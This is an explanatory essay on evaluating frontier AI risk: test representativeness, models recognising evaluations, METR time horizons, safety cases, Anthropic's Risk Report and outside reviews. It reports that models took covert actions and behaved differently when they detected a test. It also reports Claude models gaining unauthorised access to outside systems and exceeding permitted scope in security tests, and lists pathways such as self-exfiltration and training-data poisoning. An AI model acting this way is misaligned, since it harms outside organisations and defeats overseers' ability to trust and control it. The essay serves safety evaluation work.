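Ordinary users can also accidentally find failures that testers missed. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993 that a program's reliability depends on the setting in which it is used, and that test cases have to be statistically representative of real use to measure it. Testers can't meet that condition for a general-purpose model, which has too many uses to sample in the right proportions.

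*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a November 2026 paper by researchers at Google, shows how much a small change in a question can matter. The researchers wrote 544 prompts that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture, and grouped them into 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. They ran every prompt six times on each of 18 models. On a single try, the best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly. The researchers estimated that the same five models would answer all four prompts in a family correctly, four times each, 85.8% of the time on average.

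The difference between succeeding once and succeeding every time matters when judging risk. GPT-6 Luna, one of the weaker models, was right on 74.8% of single tries. It got at least one of the 16 tries right in 98.5% of families, but all 16 right in only 25.6%. A criminal who wants a model's help with an attack may need only one good answer, so a test of dangerous ability should give the model many chances. A risk control has to work every time. An average score on single tries therefore understates the danger from a model and overstates the protection from a control.

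Failures also cluster on particular prompts. GPT-6.2 Astra, the strongest model, was right on 97.8% of single tries. If its errors had fallen at random, it would have got all 16 tries right in about 70% of families. It did so in 92.4%, because it tended to fail the same prompts repeatedly. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. That variant accounted for 78 failed tries and the other three prompts for 11 in total, so a tester who chose one of those three would probably have missed the problem.

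A large test is less informative when many of its prompts are similar. For the top 12 models, Kelly and colleagues found a correlation of 0.09 to 0.20 between results on prompts in the same family. If a developer writes 100 harmful requests and has software reword each one 100 ways, the test has 10,000 trials. With a correlation of 0.1, a standard formula from survey statistics divides that number by 1 + 99 × 0.1, or 10.9, so the test is equivalent to a little over 900 independent trials. A test with no failures would then put the upper limit on the failure rate at about 33 in 10,000 instead of 3 in 10,000.

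The benchmark includes only prompts that at least one model had failed, so its failure rates are probably higher than an ordinary user would see. It tests simple skills, not risk controls, although a filter that is itself a language model could have the same weakness.

### Models that recognise a test

Testing and use differ in a more troubling way when the model can tell them apart. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to identify which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts, drawn from 61 datasets, came from tests and which from real use. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rank the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Both did better on transcripts of models carrying out tasks with tools than on ordinary chats.

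Recognition is a problem because models behave differently when they recognize a test, as Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) found in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information from its user. The training appeared to work very well, as the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% across 26 kinds of test.

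But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably in a test. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers strengthened this awareness and more common when they weakened it. The researchers therefore couldn't rule out that some of the improvement came from models noticing the test. Both studies used models from 2025, and newer ones may recognise tests more or less often.

Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests and never misbehaves in those, but misbehaves 1% of the time when it thinks the situation is real. Testers will measure a failure rate of 0.2%, a fifth of the 1% that users will experience. If testers instead see no failures in 10,000 trials, only the 2,000 that the model took for real use are evidence about real use, so the ceiling on the failure rate rises from 3 in 10,000 to 15 in 10,000.

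In practice, a reviewer doesn't know the 80% figure. Testers can read the model's written reasoning for signs that it recognises a test, but a model may recognise one without writing that down. They can also make tests more realistic, for example by reusing records of real tasks, but that doesn't establish whether the model mistakes them for real tasks.

### Drawing out what a model can do

Tests of ability differ from tests of controls because the danger is a score that is too low. In Humanity's First Exam, the score depended heavily on how much computing time the testers allowed. Many current models can spend more or less effort reasoning before they answer. Gemini 3.6 Flash got all 16 tries right in 8.0% of families at minimum effort and in 44.7% at high effort. Claude Sonnet 5.5 rose from 35.3% at low effort to 67.6% at maximum effort. A developer who tested only at the low-effort setting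 would have badly underestimated what customers could get from the same model.

Even careful testers are finding the ability of AI models harder to measure. METR, a nonprofit that tests these models, is known for measuring their "time horizon". It gives models a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long people take to do the same tasks. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time.

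By March 2026, the models were close to the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. Cotra, who works at METR, reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The task set contained few very long tasks, and METR had often guessed how long people would need for those instead of timing them. A developer with a capability threshold of 24 hours could not have determined from this result whether the model had exceeded it.

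Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), an outside analysis, gives further reason for caution. Fithian reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range. So going from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

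*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that an error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would move the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the rate at which the horizons doubled changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This suggests that time horizons are better evidence of how fast ability is growing than of whether a given model has reached a given level, which is what a capability threshold depends on.

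In November 2026, METR published results from a larger set of tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the additions included much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. But they rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

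Experts must spend time on such ratings and may disagree about them, whereas a computer can check whether a program runs. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on these tasks to remain hard to establish. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that many programmers now run several AI agents at once, which complicates any measure based on how long a task takes.

Tests can also make a model look more capable than it is in practice. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* acknowledges that its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work, and that models do noticeably worse when people judge their work as a whole than when an algorithm scores it. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models did worse on tasks its employees gave them than on METR's original tasks.

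*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the task lengths that models handled inside OpenAI and Google, at an 80% success rate, with lengths projected from benchmark scores. The projected lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The exact ratios deserve little weight because the projections rely on converting one benchmark into another. People also disagree about what explains the gap.

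If scores overstate ability, the consequences depend on what the model is for. A developer testing whether a model is dangerous may apply unnecessary controls or wrongly hold the model back. But if the developer plans to use the model as a control, such as to monitor other AI systems' work, an inflated score could lead the developer to release a system wrongly. A control usually needs to work far more than half the time, but METR doesn't publish a time horizon at 99% success because measuring one accurately would take many more tasks.

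### The zone of ambiguity

Several of these difficulties arise together when developers try to determine whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. When Anthropic (2026) announced the third version of its safety policy in February, it said that its capability thresholds had turned out to be less clear than it had expected. Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the company couldn't determine whether they had crossed it, a situation it called the "zone of ambiguity".

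Anthropic's quick tests mostly measure biological knowledge. When its models failed these tests, the company could argue that the risk was low, since a model that doesn't know the basics is unlikely to be much help in making a weapon. Its models now pass most of the tests, so it can no longer argue this. But passing doesn't show that the risk is high, because making a weapon also takes materials, equipment and practical skill in a laboratory.

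The same test can give useful evidence that a model is harmless but almost none that it is dangerous, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model would give dangerous help. Suppose also that 99% of dangerous models would pass the quick test, as would 95% of harmless ones, because they were trained on the same textbooks. If the model fails, the reviewer's estimate should drop to about 2%, but if it passes, the estimate should rise only to 10.4%. As models improve, nearly all of them pass, and the result no longer helps the reviewer tell dangerous models from harmless ones.

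A better test would measure whether people accomplish more in a real laboratory with the model than without it. Anthropic supported an extensive trial of this kind, but the results were ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available before the trials finish. According to Cotra, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5. At that pace, two new models would come out during a six-month trial.

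A trial result can still be useful even when it arrives after a more able model has succeeded the one tested. If the older model gave people substantial help, the newer one very probably would too, unless the developer had removed the relevant knowledge or added controls. But if the older model gave no help, the reviewer learns little about the newer one. A slow trial can therefore justify keeping controls more easily than removing them.

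Anthropic responded by applying the stronger controls to models that might have crossed a threshold, without waiting for proof. But it also acknowledged that its own uncertainty made it harder to persuade governments and other companies to act.

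## Combining the evidence into an argument for safety

A test of the hospital's sepsis alert measures how often it misses sepsis in past patients. Someone still has to argue that the patients on the ward are similar to those in the test, that nurses will catch enough of the missed cases, and that the ward is running the software that passed. A safety case puts these steps into a structured, written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting.

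### How a safety case works

An argument for safety has a main claim, usually that the system is acceptably safe for a particular use, and sub-claims that would together establish it. Each sub-claim needs evidence and a reason why that evidence supports it. The argument also includes the assumptions behind each step and the doubts that would defeat that step if they proved correct.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases to 1965, in the British nuclear industry. British law has required them for offshore oil and gas installations since 1992, and carmakers and hospitals now use them too. Engineers often draw a safety case's argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, with the main claim at the top and lines running down through the sub-claims to the evidence. By 2014, about three-quarters of British military aircraft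 had a safety case in this notation.

Safety cases suit regulators who set a goal and let the company choose how to meet it. If the rule is that a plant must be acceptably safe, the company has to argue that it is, because an inspector can't measure safety with a gauge the way they can measure the thickness of a steel wall. Engineers in industries regulated this way start writing the case when they start designing the system, and revise it until the system is retired.

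### A case for the sepsis alert

Suppose the hospital chooses the frozen learned model. The hospital's top claim is that the alert is acceptably safe on the adult wards, where the limit is ten late treatments a year from missed cases. As before, there are 400 sepsis patients a year, and nurses notice 60% of the cases the alert misses. To stay within the limit, the alert can miss at most 6.25% of cases, since 400 × 0.0625 × 0.4 = 10.

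The earlier test on 200 patients can't support that claim, because the true miss rate could have been as high as 9%. So the hospital tests the alert on 2,000 patients, and it misses 100. The best estimate is still 5%, but the 95% confidence interval now runs from about 4% to just over 6%, which is barely enough. The rest of the case might look like this:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | A doubt that would defeat it |
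|---|---|---|
| The alert misses at most 6.25% of cases on these wards | The test on 2,000 past patients | More patients on these wards take beta blockers |
| Nurses notice at least 60% of the missed cases | An audit of ward rounds | Nurses check less carefully once they trust the alert |
| False alarms do no serious harm | A month's trial on two wards | The trial took place in a quiet month |
| The software works on the wards as it did in the test | A checksum and a comparison of its inputs | The laboratory starts reporting results in different units |
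| The hospital would notice if any of this changed | A monthly count of late treatments | Staff record late treatments inconsistently |

The claim about nurses is probably the weakest. If the hospital audited the rounds before it installed the alert, the 60% was measured when nurses had no software to rely on. If nurses noticed only 40% of missed cases afterwards, a 5% miss rate would lead to 12 late treatments a year, which is over the limit. Further tests of the software would not reveal this, so the hospital should repeat the audit once the alert is running.

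### How doubt accumulates

Suppose a reviewer is 95% sure of each of the five sub-claims, and the top claim needs all of them. If the claims are independent, the chance that all five are true is 0.95^5, or 77%. If they are not, the chance can be anywhere from 75% to 95%. It is 75% if at most one claim can be false, because the five 5% chances of error then add up to 25%. It is 95% if the claims would all be false together, perhaps because of a single cause such as a severe staff shortage.

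To be 95% sure that five independent claims are all true, the reviewer would have to be about 99% sure of each. If she were 95% sure of each of 20 independent claims, she would be only 36% sure that all of them were true, and a safety case for a complicated system can have far more than 20.

A 23% chance that some claim is false does not mean there is a 23% chance that the alert is over its limit. If nurses notice 58% of missed cases instead of 60%, the claim is false, but the best estimate rises only from eight late treatments to 8.4. The reviewer has still lost the assurance that the argument was meant to provide.

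### When the argument itself may be wrong

In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg considered what this kind of doubt does to very small estimates of risk. Their main example was the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, which physicists had argued would not destroy the Earth. Such an argument gives the right probability only if its theory, model and calculations are sound, so the overall probability has to allow for a flaw:

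P(disaster) = P(sound) × P(disaster if sound) + P(flawed) × P(disaster if flawed)

Suppose the risk is one in a million if a safety argument is sound and one in a thousand if it is flawed, and there is a 1% chance that it is flawed. The sound case contributes 0.99 in a million to the overall risk and the flawed case contributes 10 in a million, for a total of about 11 in a million. More than nine-tenths of the risk therefore comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

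Refining the calculation would hardly help, since even lowering the estimate from one in a million to one in a billion would leave the total at about 10 in a million. Halving the chance of a flaw would reduce the total to 6 in a million. Adding a second argument that shared no assumptions with the first, and also had a 1% chance of being flawed, would reduce it to about 1.1 in a million, because the chance of both being flawed is only 1 in 10,000.

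The one-in-a-thousand figure is the weak point of this reasoning. A flawed argument can still reach a true conclusion, and if the risk is one in a million anyway, the flaw makes no difference. Nobody can derive the figure from the argument being questioned, and someone determined to stop a project could pick an alarmingly high one. So the formula can't establish that a risk is high, but it does limit how much reassurance we can take from a single argument.

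Anthropic has had to revise a risk rating because of a problem like this. It runs filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026, a period that includes February, when Anthropic rated the risk. The blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company has since changed that rating from "very low" to "low". More careful estimates of how well the filters worked would not have caught the error, because the filters were off for the contractors' conversations.

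### Anthropic's argument about misalignment

One of the most detailed public arguments about the safety of an AI model is Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), released on 14 August and covering the period up to 15 July. Its 186 pages deal with misaligned models, the automation of research, and chemical and biological weapons. The part on misalignment is the most explicitly structured and mainly concerns Claude Mythos 5 and "Model 2", a somewhat more capable model that Anthropic uses internally and does not plan to release.

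Anthropic counts a computation inside a model as misaligned if it could affect the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution. The constitution is the company's statement of how Claude should behave. The danger, which excludes honest mistakes, is that a model working inside an organisation uses its access to tamper with systems or decisions, making a later catastrophe more likely.

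Anthropic lists eight pathways to such a catastrophe. For example, a model could deliberately do poor work on safety research, poison the training data of its successors, copy itself to computers outside the company's control, or undermine decisions within a government. Anthropic divides misalignment into known and unknown kinds. Unknown misalignment may be pervasive, appearing across a wide range of inputs, or context-dependent, appearing only in conditions narrow enough for testers to miss. For each kind, the risk is the probability that it exists, times the harm it would cause, times the fraction of that harm the risk controls would fail to prevent.

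The argument has eight main claims:

| What the claim concerns | Anthropic's verdict | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| Strong covert capabilities | Unlikely | Models do badly in tests of hidden reasoning and action |
| Expected harm from known misalignment | Low | Observed misbehaviour mostly seems aimed at finishing the task |
| Unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment | Very unlikely | It would probably have shown up in earlier models, training or tests |
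| Expected harm from unknown, severe, context-dependent misalignment | Low | A model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe |
| Controls preventing catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment | Likely | A model would have to try repeatedly, and staff would catch at least one attempt |
| Controls preventing catastrophe from unknown pervasive misalignment | Somewhat likely | Less evidence, since this is the worst case |
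| The eight pathways as a guide to the danger | Sufficient | Anthropic tried to think of others |
| Risk from misalignment that someone engineers on purpose | Low | It is hard to do undetected, and few people have a motive |

Much of the argument for safety depends on models lacking "covert capabilities", the abilities they would need to evade oversight deliberately, such as planning without leaving a trace in their written reasoning. Anthropic often argues that it would have seen a certain kind of misalignment and hasn't, but this is good evidence only if the model couldn't have hidden it. The company acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if models did have covert capabilities.

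An example with invented numbers shows how much a shared assumption can matter. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has strong covert capabilities. If it does, there is a 10% chance that it is dangerously misaligned and an 80% chance that the controls fail. If it doesn't, those chances are 0.5% and 5%. Averaged over both cases, the chance of misalignment is about 1% and the chance that the controls fail is about 9%. A reviewer who multiplied those two averages would put the risk of both at 0.09%. The correct figure is 0.42%, about five times as high, because the controls are most likely to fail in the same case where misalignment is most likely.

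The claim that pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" raises a similar problem. Anthropic supports it with four lines of evidence, and says that two make such misalignment "unlikely" and the other two only "somewhat unlikely". Weak reasons can add up to a strong one if they are independent, but the evidence from earlier models and the evidence from tests of the current ones both depend on misalignment being visible. So does part of the evidence from experiments in which Anthropic trained models to misbehave, because Anthropic expects such behaviour to be easy to spot.

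Anthropic states four limitations. Models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, may recognise tests more often, and may have context-dependent misalignment that is more harmful and harder to find than it expects. Their abilities and tendencies may also change suddenly as they grow. With any of the first three, a model could be dangerous while the evidence still looked reassuring.

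### From "very low" to "low"

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), the company's first trial of such a document, rated this kind of risk from Claude Opus 4 as "very low". Anthropic used the same phrase for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In April, it described the risk from Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models", and reported errors in its own work that reflected a standard of rigour too low for more capable models. It raised the rating to "low" in August.

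Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during security tests. Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic knew of three of the four cases by the end of July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts.

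In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 went beyond the permitted scope and affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic had not reviewed those transcripts when it published the August report.

Anthropic thought its eight claims probably still supported a risk rating of "very low", but it chose "low" because it had become less certain. That choice is reasonable under Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg's formula. In their example, if the chance that the argument is flawed rises from 1% to 5%, the total risk rises from 11 to about 51 in a million, even though the risk estimated in the argument is still one in a million. The incidents could justify a higher rating without coming close to a catastrophe, if they made it more likely that Anthropic was wrong about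 how its models behave or how well it was watching them.

Events after the report give reason for both concern and some reassurance. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, dating from January, in a set of transcripts its search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. This is considerable evidence about incidents of this kind, although Claude did the second stage of the search.

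thezvi argues that "very low" was never available. Total risk includes the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, which Anthropic rates as "low", and a sum can't be smaller than one of its parts. This seems right if "low" means the same thing in both places, but Anthropic doesn't appear to define its risk levels strictly enough for a reader to tell. thezvi would be inclined to call the overall risk "medium".

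### Arguing towards a conclusion

People whose task is to argue that a system is safe will tend to look for reasons to think so. Safety engineers call the result "paper safety", meaning documents that rubber-stamp a decision. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, has criticised safety cases for AI on similar grounds, and wants developers to concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a good safety case is a way of collecting evidence about hazards throughout development, so the criticism applies only to bad ones.

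thezvi objects that a company can't learn much about unexpected dangers from having an answer to each danger on its own list, just as a teacher can't learn much about students from questions they have already seen. Anthropic has no complete list of dangers to work from, so some gap in its eight pathways is unavoidable. But the difficulty of finding other pathways is weak evidence that none exist.

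Outside readers can correct for some of the authors' bias. For the 2025 pilot, an internal team and METR each wrote a review after seeing evidence that wasn't in the report. Both agreed with the overall rating but doubted some of the arguments. Bowman and colleagues say the exercise led Anthropic to substantially revise its account of the threats and change how it trains models, which suggests that it did more than confirm a decision already made. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought the models might have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

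A published argument also lets readers disagree with it. thezvi was initially sceptical of these reports but came to value them for disclosing mistakes Anthropic could have kept quiet. However, he became modestly less confident that the risk was low, because he had expected stronger arguments.

In an influential early paper on AI safety cases, Clymer and colleagues suggested that reviewers read a "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. These objections are a reason not to rely on a risk case alone, but less clearly a reason to do without an opposing argument when the only other argument is the developer's.

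### Words in place of numbers

Two readers could accept the same argument and still disagree about whether to release the model, because one may take "unlikely" to mean 5% and the other 30%. In the invented example above, the total risk was 0.42% when the chance of strong covert capabilities was 5%. If that chance is 30% and everything else stays the same, the total is 2.4%, almost six times as high.

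Verbal labels can also hide changes in risk. Anthropic kept the label "very low" in April even though it judged the risk to be higher than before, so a reader who saw only the label would have missed the change.

The strongest objection to putting a precise figure on the chance that a model is hiding something is that nobody has the data to do it, so a number could give a guess more authority than it deserves. Feakins and colleagues accept qualitative arguments as a normal part of safety engineering and expect many quantitative methods to work poorly for frontier AI. But a developer could instead give a range, such as "between 1% and 20%". Even a range that wide would let reviewers check whether the conclusion follows from the claims, and see later whether the developer had changed its mind.

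### How AI safety cases depart from older practice

Feakins and colleagues think AI researchers use the term "safety case" without adopting enough of the method. They mainly object that most safety-case work on frontier AI concerns the decision to release a finished model. Aircraft engineers show that an engine is safe by pointing to the choices they made throughout its design to prevent failure, as well as to its test results. An equivalent case for AI would cover which data the developer removed before training, why it chose one training method over another, and how it will monitor the model after release.

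They also find gaps in the arguments. One published sketch claims that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack and cites evidence, but doesn't explain why the evidence is enough. The missing step is often an assumption about testing. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) says that safety cases often depend on the assumptions that a model which doesn't show an ability in tests probably can't use it to cause harm, and that testers will see early signs of a dangerous ability before the ability itself. If a safety case states these assumptions, reviewers can at least challenge them.

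A safety argument can also be too narrow in scope. Clymer and colleagues concentrate on catastrophes that cause billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model that pursues the wrong goal becomes a hazard only when the damage reaches that level. thezvi similarly criticizes Anthropic's report for leaving out harm that a model does incidentally while pursuing another goal. He thinks recent failures at OpenAI, which led to a hack of the AI company Hugging Face, mostly involved harm of that kind.

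Developers can reply that these methods were developed for machines whose parts engineers understand, and that frontier AI has no settled standards from which to derive detailed requirements. Narrowing the scope to catastrophes also makes the argument manageable. Feakins and colleagues accept that the field is new and its testing is rigorous, but they think the older methods would still help. Their own example starts from the claim that a model does not lead to catastrophe and supports it with evidence from development, release and later use.

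Their criticism seems to apply less to Anthropic's August report than to the earlier sketches. Anthropic discusses how it trained the models, discloses mistakes it made in training, and describes a review it carries out before its own staff start using a new model. But that review is short and relies mostly on evidence from earlier versions of the model.

The older industries also expect a safety case to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. Bowman and colleagues called their pilot a "risk report" because they were estimating the risk, not arguing that Anthropic had reduced it to a level set in advance. The name was candid, but the report still lacks an acceptance criterion. If the hospital reported only that the number of late treatments was "low", nobody could tell whether the alert was within its limit of ten.

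## How regulators and outside reviewers check a developer's claims

Readers of a developer's risk report can look for gaps in its reasoning, but they can't tell from the report whether the evidence is accurate or what the developer left out. Checking this requires someone outside the company to examine the evidence, and how much they can establish depends on the terms they work under.

### What a reviewer needs

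Suppose the hospital asks an outside reviewer to check its safety case for the sepsis alert. She needs access to the 2,000 patient records behind the test, because a summary might omit the fact that the hospital left out patients on beta blockers. She also needs to know enough medicine and statistics to suspect a gap like that. If each record takes 15 minutes to read, all 2,000 would take more than 12 working weeks. In one week she could read 160. If the hospital had mislabelled 20 of the 2,000, she would have about a one-in-five chance of missing every error.

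An outside reviewer of a hospital's AI alert may go easy on the hospital if it pays her and can choose someone else next year, so she needs independence. She also needs the right to publish. Suppose hospitals commission ten reviews of such alerts and four are unfavourable. If the hospitals block three of those four, the public sees six favourable reviews out of seven instead of six out of ten. If she finds that the alert is over its limit, patients are no safer until someone with the power to switch it off does so.

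Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise and independence among the requirements for evaluators, and says they shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, adds that tests should be repeatable, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). If nobody else can repeat a test, readers have to trust whoever ran it.

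### Whether a process exists and whether a control works

The hospital's safety case relies on a monthly count of late treatments. The reviewer can confirm that this process exists by finding the written procedure and the signed form for each month. To learn whether it works, she has to count the late treatments in one month's patient records herself. If the form lists three and she finds seven, the control has failed even though the paperwork is in order.

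The gap in Anthropic's bioweapon filters was a failure of this kind. A reviewer could have confirmed that the company had filters, had tested them and had a policy for using them, and still missed that they weren't running on contractors' conversations. To find the gap, she could have randomly sampled conversations from every source and checked that the filter had run on each. By the 3/n bound, she would need about 300 conversations to catch a filter that skips 1% of them, and about 3,000 to catch one that skips 0.1%. She would also need to sample from complete logs, since a company that overlooked contractors when applying its filters may also have left their conversations out of the logs.

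### Scoring the written policies

Checking documents takes far fewer resources, and anyone can do it once a company publishes them. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the organisation SaferAI scored the policies for managing catastrophic risks that 12 AI companies published after a 2024 international summit in Seoul. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each company on every criterion and gave supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement for each score.

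Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would score 54%.

| Part of the policy | Median score | Score from matching the best company on each criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

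Governance has the largest gap, perhaps because companies can copy practices such as internal audit from other industries, while methods for analysing frontier AI risks are still in development. Even so, seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Most also scored near zero on committing to search for unknown risks. For major decisions such as pausing development, the policies often use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate". Some companies weakened their commitments in later versions without clearly explaining why.

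The scores measure what companies wrote in their policies. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a policy may not reflect what a company does, that they scored whether a commitment was present and not how good it was, and that scoring involves judgement. Anthropic got 75% for having a dedicated executive risk officer because its policy describes a similar role in detail, but that doesn't show whether the officer has ever delayed a release. A company that promised a lot and did little of it could score higher than a company with careful staff and a thin policy.

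The scoring criteria are also open to dispute. They follow a framework by Siméon Campos and colleagues, and Campos is also an author of the scoring study. A difference of a few points between companies therefore deserves little weight. Anthropic has also rewritten its policy since it was scored. The low scores on risk tolerance are more informative, because outsiders can't tell whether a company has kept to its policy if the policy doesn't state how much risk is too much.

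### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has checked Anthropic's work in several ways, on very different terms. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, METR could test the model remotely for ten business days, and it tested the model on five tasks (METR, 2026). METR drafted a summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR wrote that this work was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

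To evaluate Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information that Anthropic supplied: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR ran only a few tests of its own. A reader told that METR "evaluated" a model before release could easily assume a more thorough review.

A reviewer of a risk report has to judge an argument. Anthropic's February 2026 report concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. In May, METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence in the report inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that METR thought was too small and badly framed, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on the report alone. It agreed because later evidence,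 including its own tests, suggested that the model couldn't do the research.

Anthropic's report drew on internal evidence that the company did not publish, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* did not judge whether leaving this evidence out was appropriate.

METR reviewed two parts of the August report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work as relatively lightweight. They saw only the internal version of the report, so they could judge whether the argument followed from the evidence but couldn't check the evidence itself. Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes after Anthropic's comments.

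METR had much more information for its review of the part on automated research, including a private version of the report and extensive internal data. In that review, METR accepted the "low" rating but thought the models might already have crossed the early warning threshold.

### A threshold of two

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the policy's threshold as two conditions. The first is met if Anthropic observes or expects that its models are improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. The second is met if the increase plausibly comes from AI automating research, not from growth in computing power or other inputs.

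*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that Anthropic's public report described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

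The public sentence wasn't false, but a reader would have concluded from it that Anthropic was below its threshold, when the private estimate showed that the company couldn't be sure. A reviewer who only looked for false statements would have missed this.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much Anthropic's AI research and development had sped up. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Brinsa reports that METR got more access than it expected, though Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models for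 this assessment.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The public part of the evidence is a combined benchmark score, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

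If we treat 1.9 as the midpoint and assume a bell curve on a logarithmic scale between 1.9 and 2.8, there is about a 40% chance that the true figure is two or more. But the interval covers only the uncertainty in the models' scores, and the result also depends on the baseline. The policy compares progress with the *fastest* sustained earlier rate. If that rate was 10% above the average for METR's baseline period, progress at twice the average would be only 1.8 times the fastest rate.

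Cotra thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold. She was speaking for herself, not METR, and had not worked on the assessment or seen the unredacted version. Anthropic told investors in a filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. If Anthropic had built in a safety margin, for example by committing to act at 1.5, it would not have mattered much whether the true figure was 1.9 or 2.1.

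### What redactions hide

Under the terms of the October assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether the findings depended on it. METR shared its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help its competitors move faster.

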